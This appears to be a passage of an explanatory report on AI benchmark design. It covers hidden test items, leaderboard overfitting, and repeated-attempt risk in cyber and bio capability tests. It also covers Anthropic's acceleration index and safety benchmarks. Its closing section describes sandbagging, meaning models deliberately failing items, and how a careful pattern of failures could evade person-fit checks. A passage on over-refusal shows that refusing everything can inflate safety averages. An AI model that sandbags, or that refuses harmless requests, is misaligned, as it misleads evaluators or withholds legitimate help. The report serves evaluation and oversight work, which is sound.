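Hiding test items is the most direct way to stop developers from preparing for specific ones. Replacing the items regularly also works, because old answers become useless. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that neither method hides the mix of tasks the items come from. If the mix contains too many competition problems, every new set will too, and a developer can specialise in them without seeing any items in advance. Drawing tasks at random from a mix that developers can't predict encourages them to train more broadly. But a test needs many items to distinguish between similar models, and each round of disclosed items reveals more about the mix. The lab therefore recommends that evaluators keep correcting the mix as they find gaps in it, so that what developers learn about it goes out of date.

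Evaluators can still tell developers what to aim for. The chapter suggests publishing a precise description of the skill and a practice test, while keeping the real test private. A model that does well on the practice test but worse than expected on the private one has probably learned the practice test rather than the skill. Evaluators have to base that expectation on other models' results on both tests, as GPT-5.4 mini's scores on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench illustrate.

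It is less clear how much keeping test items private would change investment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market of developers, consumers and investors to study what happens when evaluators do this. The gap between published scores and consumers' satisfaction changed in different ways across benchmarks, and the paper presents its results only as hypotheses about real markets.

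Changes in the pool don't affect frozen weights, but publishing the weights shows developers which items are most worth memorising, so the items should stay hidden. Frozen weights also make it harder to add new items, because each one needs its own difficulty estimate. A designer could instead fix the total weight of each expert-assigned difficulty tier and replace the items within it.

#### Limits on feedback

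Even when test items are hidden, a developer can use scores to learn about them by submitting many slightly different models and keeping those that score well. Repeating this gradually selects for luck on that particular test. If 1,000 equally good models each have a 50% chance on every item of a 100-item test, the best will typically score about 16 points above the average. With the inverse weights from the example, it will score about 25 points above, because the score depends heavily on a few items with large weights.

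One defence is the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a leaderboard supports many weightings. A submission that is mediocre on average may be the best under some weighting, so the leaderboard has to publish more results.

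The researchers tested this with simulated attacks on four benchmarks. Each attack submitted thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two real models. It then combined the routers that received favourable feedback into a final one by majority vote. The researchers counted a false winner whenever the final router came first on the items used for the feedback but not on held-back items.

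| Benchmark | False winners with task-by-task feedback | False winners with one fixed average |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| **Average** | **95.2%** | **48.5%** |

Both kinds of feedback were already limited. The attacker saw a router's task scores only if no earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one, and saw the average only when that average set a record. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than most leaderboards would accept from one developer. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

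Publishing a single score with fixed weights is therefore safer than publishing detailed results while a hidden test is in use. Readers still need the detailed results, which is a reason to release them once the test is no longer in use, if its replacement has new items.

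## What the choice means for measuring dangerous capabilities

A company buying a coding model cares how well it does on typical work. A government or developer assessing risk needs to know whether a model can do something harmful at all, such as breaking into a company's network. A model that fails nine times in ten would be of little use for ordinary work, but it could still be dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. An average over many test items can hide that danger, however the items are weighted.

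### Rare successes and repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A 10% success rate becomes 65% over ten attempts and 95% over 29. Even a 1% success rate becomes 63% over 100 attempts.

Raw accuracy doesn't show whether repeated attempts help. Suppose two models each score 10% on a test of ten attacks. One is erratic, with a 10% chance of success at every attack. The other is a specialist that always succeeds at one attack and always fails at the other nine. An attacker who needs one particular attack and can try it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding with the erratic model, but only a 10% chance that the specialist can do that attack at all. An attacker who can use any of the ten should prefer the specialist, which succeeds at its one attack on the first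 attempt. Testers can tell the two models apart only by running each item several times and reporting the results item by item.

The formula also assumes that each attempt takes few resources, that the attacker can recognise a success, and that a failure doesn't alert the target. These assumptions are reasonable for someone testing an exploit on their own computer, but less so for someone attacking a network that people are watching.

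Repetition also limits what testers can conclude from failures. If a model fails all $n$ attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, using the usual 95% standard. An attacker who makes $m$ attempts could then succeed with a probability of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{m/n}.$$

If the tester makes as many attempts as the attacker, this limit is 95%, so the test rules out almost nothing. With ten times as many attempts, the limit falls to 26%. Lowering it to 5% takes 58 times as many.

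A test on the Firefox browser shows how quickly rare successes can become common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox bugs into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test with 250 attempts per model, in which a full exploit scores 1 and partial control of the program scores 0.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the results for four models with their safeguards switched off. The last two columns of the table are derived from those results.

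| Model | Full exploit | At least partial control | Average score | Chance of a full exploit in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8.8% | 4% | 0%, but possibly up to 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% | 39% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 86.8% | 79% | nearly 100% |

Mythos Preview's average score is twice that of Opus 4.8, but its rate of full exploits is eight times as high. Over ten attempts the gap narrows, because Opus 4.8 would probably succeed too. The relevant comparison depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

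Anthropic found that almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, even though the 250 attempts started from 50 different groups of crashes. The test was therefore closer to 250 attempts at one problem than to five attempts at each of 50, which makes the formula for repeated attempts more reasonable here. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. It used four different bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 used only one. For a defender deciding what to patch, the number of usable bugs may matter more than the success rate.

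The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these figures don't measure the chance of taking over a real user's computer. With the default safeguards on, neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 scored any points.

### Difficulty and harm

None of the four weighting approaches accounts for how much damage a success could do. An olympiad problem that only one model can solve is harmless despite its difficulty, whereas an easy step can be dangerous if it is the one an attacker lacks.

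Suppose an attack has three steps that must all succeed, and the attacker is a skilled programmer who doesn't speak the target's language. The attacker uses the model for any step it does better than they do.

| Step | Attacker alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Write a convincing message in the target's language | 5% | 90% |
| Write code that exploits a weakness | 80% | 10% |
| Copy the data out unnoticed | 90% | 50% |

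Without the model, the attack succeeds 3.6% of the time (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9). With the model writing the message, it succeeds 65% of the time. Nearly all of the danger comes from the step at which the model succeeds most often. If solve rates in the calibration pool resembled this model's, inverse solve-rate weighting would give the exploit step nine times the weight of the message step. Yet raising the model's success rate at exploits from 10% to 60% would not help this attacker.

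It would help a novice who speaks the language but can't program. If the novice relies on the model for the last two steps and writes the message successfully 90% of the time, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 4.5% to 27%. A step's importance therefore depends on who the attacker is, and no response matrix contains that information.

Anthropic takes this into account in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It says a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A model that can't give a well-funded team this missing expertise doesn't cross the threshold, however many other hard questions it can answer.

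Average test scores may not show which model is more dangerous. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, or slightly better, on its automated biology and chemistry tests. It then asked both to plan a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000 and produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one run. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, and produced 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another. Anthropic judged Opus 5 the less capable of the two for this kind of threat. Three runs are little evidence by themselves, but finishing a long project is a necessary step that short test items don't measure.

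### A separate scale for cybersecurity

Combining cybersecurity with mathematics and science in one score can hide a change in the skill an assessor is worried about. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity had a fifth of the weight. On such a scale, a model whose odds of success rose tenfold on cybersecurity tasks alone would gain only about 80 points, compared with 400 if its odds rose tenfold on every task.

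In July, CAISI therefore fitted two 1PL models, one to all its benchmarks and one to the cybersecurity benchmarks alone. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on the overall scale and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the cybersecurity scale, so it lagged by about six months overall and about four months in cybersecurity.

That difference is small, and GLM-5.2 only roughly matches Opus 4.6. On the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 in CAISI's earlier evaluation. The shorter lag still matters because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards. CAISI also found that the model never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing exploits.

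A cybersecurity scale also has to combine different skills. In ExploitBench, CAISI's other current cybersecurity test, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The last two columns of the table below show the published percentages averaged in two ways.

| | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Equal weight per benchmark | Equal weight per task |
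|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | 61.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | 43.3% | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |

Mythos Preview leads if the two benchmarks count equally, but GPT-5.5 leads if every task counts equally. An assessor who is mainly worried about new browser exploits has good reason to look only at ExploitBench.

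### Attacks scored step by step

A real attack requires many actions in the right order, which a set of separate questions can't test. Evaluators test this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through until it reaches a goal such as stealing data. Anthropic reports that an outside tester gave an early version of Mythos Preview several private ranges. It was the first model to complete one from start to finish, carrying out a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on another range that simulated the control systems of physical equipment. The ranges had no active defenders, so completing one is evidence only about poorly protected networks.

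A tester can score a model on a cyber range by whether it completes the whole attack or by how many steps it completes. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, the model has the same chance of completing each one, and the first failure ends the attempt.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Whole attack succeeds | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.6 | 4% | 35% |
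| 95% | 14.9 | 21% | 91% |
| 98% | 22.3 | 55% | nearly 100% |

The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning than the completion rate. A model that never finishes in a handful of attempts can still be getting further each time, and a tester who records only completed attacks would miss that progress until the model was close to reliable. But the average can also understate the risk. In the first row, the model completes less than a third of the steps on average, yet an attacker with ten attempts has a 35% chance of success.

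Counting every step equally also hides how the successes are distributed. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per flaw, some for reproducing a crash and others for running the attacker's own code. If one model always earns the eight easiest flags and another earns all 16 in half its attempts and none in the rest, both average eight, but only the second can take control of the program. Testers should therefore report the completion rate next to the average.

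Either score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the tester's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further than the model did in the test.

### Anthropic's index and AI research

Anthropic also assesses whether AI is speeding up the development of AI. Under its policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic takes to mean compressing two years of progress into one.

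Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index to look for acceleration in AI capabilities. Its version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic plots the scores of its record-setting models against time and picks one release as a breakpoint. It fits one straight line before the breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the later rate of improvement divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means capability is rising twice as fast as before.

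For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at Opus 4.6.

A single jump can produce such a wide range. Suppose capability rises by $s$ points a year, and then one model lands $e$ points above the trend, $t$ years after the breakpoint. The later line has to climb the extra $e$ points in that time, so

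$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{s + e/t}{s} = 1 + \frac{e}{s\,t}.$$

With a trend of 15 points a year, the same 6-point jump gives a ratio of 3.4 if the breakpoint was two months earlier and 2.0 if it was five months earlier. If later models improve at the old rate, the ratio gradually falls back towards 1.

The distance above the trend is therefore easier to interpret. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which is within the error.

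#### Too few hard benchmarks

Most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is uncertain. Anthropic gives Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as one example. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic ran, in all ten trials, so the result shows its minimum ability but not how much more it can do.

The published error bars may understate this problem. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This measures how much the score depends on which existing benchmarks the index includes, but not how benchmarks that don't exist yet would change it. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

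In May, Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Its score of 155.5 was between those of Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3). Opus 4.8 didn't set a record, so the slope ratio didn't change.

#### How later system cards read the trend

In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was not accelerating further. In July, it reported that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the line, but called the evidence inconclusive. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the April jump as a one-time event that had raised the trend line without making it steeper.

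| Model | AECI in July | AECI in September | 95% interval in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Mythos 5.1 led in September with a slightly lower score than Opus 5 had in July, because refits change earlier scores, as they do in Epoch's index.

The one-time jump is the simplest explanation of these scores, but the scores are too imprecise to establish it firmly. The interval for Mythos 5.1 is 10.8 points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the old rate. If the rate of progress had doubled, models would be only about 7 points above the shifted trend after six months. Comparisons between models within one fit are probably more precise than the separate intervals imply, because an unusual set of benchmarks tends to move all the recent scores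 together.

Even a definite bend would not show that AI had caused it. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research after interviewing the people involved, but acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Its staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, because research also needs computing power. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would therefore speed up progress by only about 30%. METR, which reviewed Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspects that the fourfold estimate was too high.

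The AECI is also an average, while the answer to the policy's question about replacing researchers depends on their scarcest skills. METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with clear and frequent feedback, but below expert level on tasks that need research judgement. As with time horizons, a high score on easily checked tasks is weak evidence of judgement. On CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's engineers had faced, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Mythos 5.1 had the higher AECI.

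Anthropic once relied on "rule-out" tasks to judge whether a model could automate research. A model that failed them would presumably be unable to, so failure was strong evidence of safety, though success proved little. Each task was meant to rule out the capability on its own, so giving it a weight in an average would defeat its purpose. Once models pass these tasks, they can no longer be used this way. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of them, and the company now bases its conclusion mainly on how the model performs in its daily work. Outsiders can't check that judgement as they could check a test score.

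### Tests of safe behaviour

A related set of benchmarks measures what models are willing to do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose study of unstable discrimination estimates used eight of these benchmarks and up to 192 models, also examined whether the eight measure the same thing. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

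Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also refused more of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing counts as failure. An average across benchmarks can therefore reward the wrong behaviour, depending on the weights. Five of the eight benchmarks, with 2,732 items in total, mainly reward refusing harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on these five and 0% on the 1,318 items of OR-Bench-Hard. If these five and OR-Bench-Hard count equally, its average is 83%, higher than that of a sensible model that scores 80% on each. If every item counts equally, its average is 67%, below the sensible model's 80%.

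It also matters whether a correct answer counts as a pass or a failure. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted 2PL to six safety benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They counted a correct answer to these questions as unsafe. Suppose only two of 20 models can answer a very specialised question. The other 18 would pass under this scoring, so inverse solve-rate weighting would treat the question as easy and give it a weight of 1.1. A question that 18 models can answer would get a weight of 10. The rule would therefore give much more weight to common knowledge than to the rare knowledge that an assessor cares about. Raw accuracy and 2PL don't have this problem, because reversing the scoring only reverses their scales.

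2PL ranked the models almost exactly as raw scores did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. It was more useful for showing how far apart the models were. On a set of hostile dialogues collected by Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A stretched scale is useful here because small differences in score can hide large differences in failure rate. A model that behaves safely 95.7% of the time fails 43 times as often as one that does so 99.9% of the time, though their scores are only about four points apart. That ratio matters more than the difference in points to someone who can send thousands of requests. However, the estimates closest to the ceiling are still the noisiest.

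### Models that hide what they can do

All of these scores reflect a model's ability only if it performs as well as it can. A model might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, if its developers, instructions or training gave it a reason to seem less capable. Refusals can also lower a score, which is why CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of American models before measuring their capabilities.

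A model that sandbags, or deliberately fails items it can solve, lowers its own ability estimate. If it is in the calibration pool, it also makes those items look harder than they are. Suppose 16 of 20 models can solve a dangerous item but eight of those deliberately fail it. The solve rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the inverse weight doubles from 1.25 to 2.5, and the 1PL difficulty rises by about 1.8 units relative to the pool. A model that solves the item then gets too much credit. More seriously, anyone who uses the inflated difficulty to predict when models will become dangerous will predict too late a date. If all the models deliberately fail the item, it looks unsolvable, and some scoring rules would drop it.

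Weights can't correct for this, but the pattern of answers may reveal it. Imagine a model that can solve everything in the ten-item example but deliberately scores 50%. If it fails items without regard to difficulty, it might solve three easy items, one medium and one hard. Its person-fit statistic $Z$ is then −3.3, which is very unusual. If it solves five easy items and nothing else, $Z$ is 0.9, which looks normal. Its accuracy and its 1PL ability are the same in both cases.

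To produce the normal pattern, a sandbagging model has to predict which items a weaker model would fail. Language models have so far been poor at predicting what is hard for students and only moderately good at predicting what is hard for AI agents, so careful sandbagging may still be difficult. It could become easier as models improve.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the check on 196 HarmBench items. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This made the models appear safer than they were, rather than less capable. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to the model's weakest category or to items that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers set the cut-off so that the check would flag 10% of ordinary models.

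| Which items the model sandbagged on | Caught by the answer pattern |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

For selective sandbagging, the check caught at least 80% of runs under every wording of the prompt. It did much worse when a model was cautious throughout, because a uniform shift looks like a different but genuine level of ability. Comparing the model with its own earlier results on a 40-item test caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught between 94% and 97% of all three types, presumably with more false alarms than either check alone. But an evaluator has no earlier results for a new model. The models in the experiment were also following a simple prompt, and a model trained to hide its abilities might be harder to catch.

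A flag is weak evidence if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tested models are sandbagging. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces eight correct flags and 99 false ones. Model B, with a $Z$ of −2.7, might well have been wrongly flagged, so the right response to a flag is to run the items again and read the answers.

### False alarms and missed capabilities

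If a missed danger costs much more than an unnecessary review, an assessor should accept many false alarms. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a dangerous capability and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. A review is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, that probability is only 4.8%.

Suppose an assessor reviews only the higher-scoring of Models A and B. The test's weighting then determines which mistakes the assessor makes. The dangerous skill might be the one that items 9 and 10 test, which only B has, or the one that item 6 tests, which only A has. Suppose also that a miss does 20 units of harm and a false alarm does 1.

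| Scoring rule | Cost if items 9 and 10 are dangerous | Cost if item 6 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights or 1PL (A scores higher) | 21 | 0 |
| 3PL with guessing (A scores higher) | 21 | 0 |
| 2PL, if hard items discriminate twice as well (B scores higher) | 0 | 21 |
| InfraBench's rule or inverse solve rate (B scores higher) | 0 | 21 |
| Target mix that covers only the dangerous items | 0 | 0 |
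| No ranking, review both models | 1 | 1 |

Extra credit for hard items helps only when the dangerous skill is hard. 3PL also treats a weak model's success on a hard item as a probable guess, when that success may be the one the assessor is looking for. 2PL can miss a dangerous skill that has little to do with general ability, because the items that test it will seem to discriminate badly. The target mix makes no mistakes in this example, but the assessor must know in advance which skill is dangerous. Reviewing both models takes almost no effort by comparison and doesn't require that knowledge.

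An assessor could instead review any model that succeeds even once on a dangerous item. This rule rarely misses a capability that shows up in testing, but broken items and lucky guesses can also trigger it. If a harmless model has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each of 40 dangerous items, it has a 33% chance of passing at least one. With four-option multiple-choice questions, guessing alone would flag practically every model. The rule therefore suits tasks where success is hard to fake, such as writing a working exploit, and a reviewer should repeat the task and read the record before acting on a pass.
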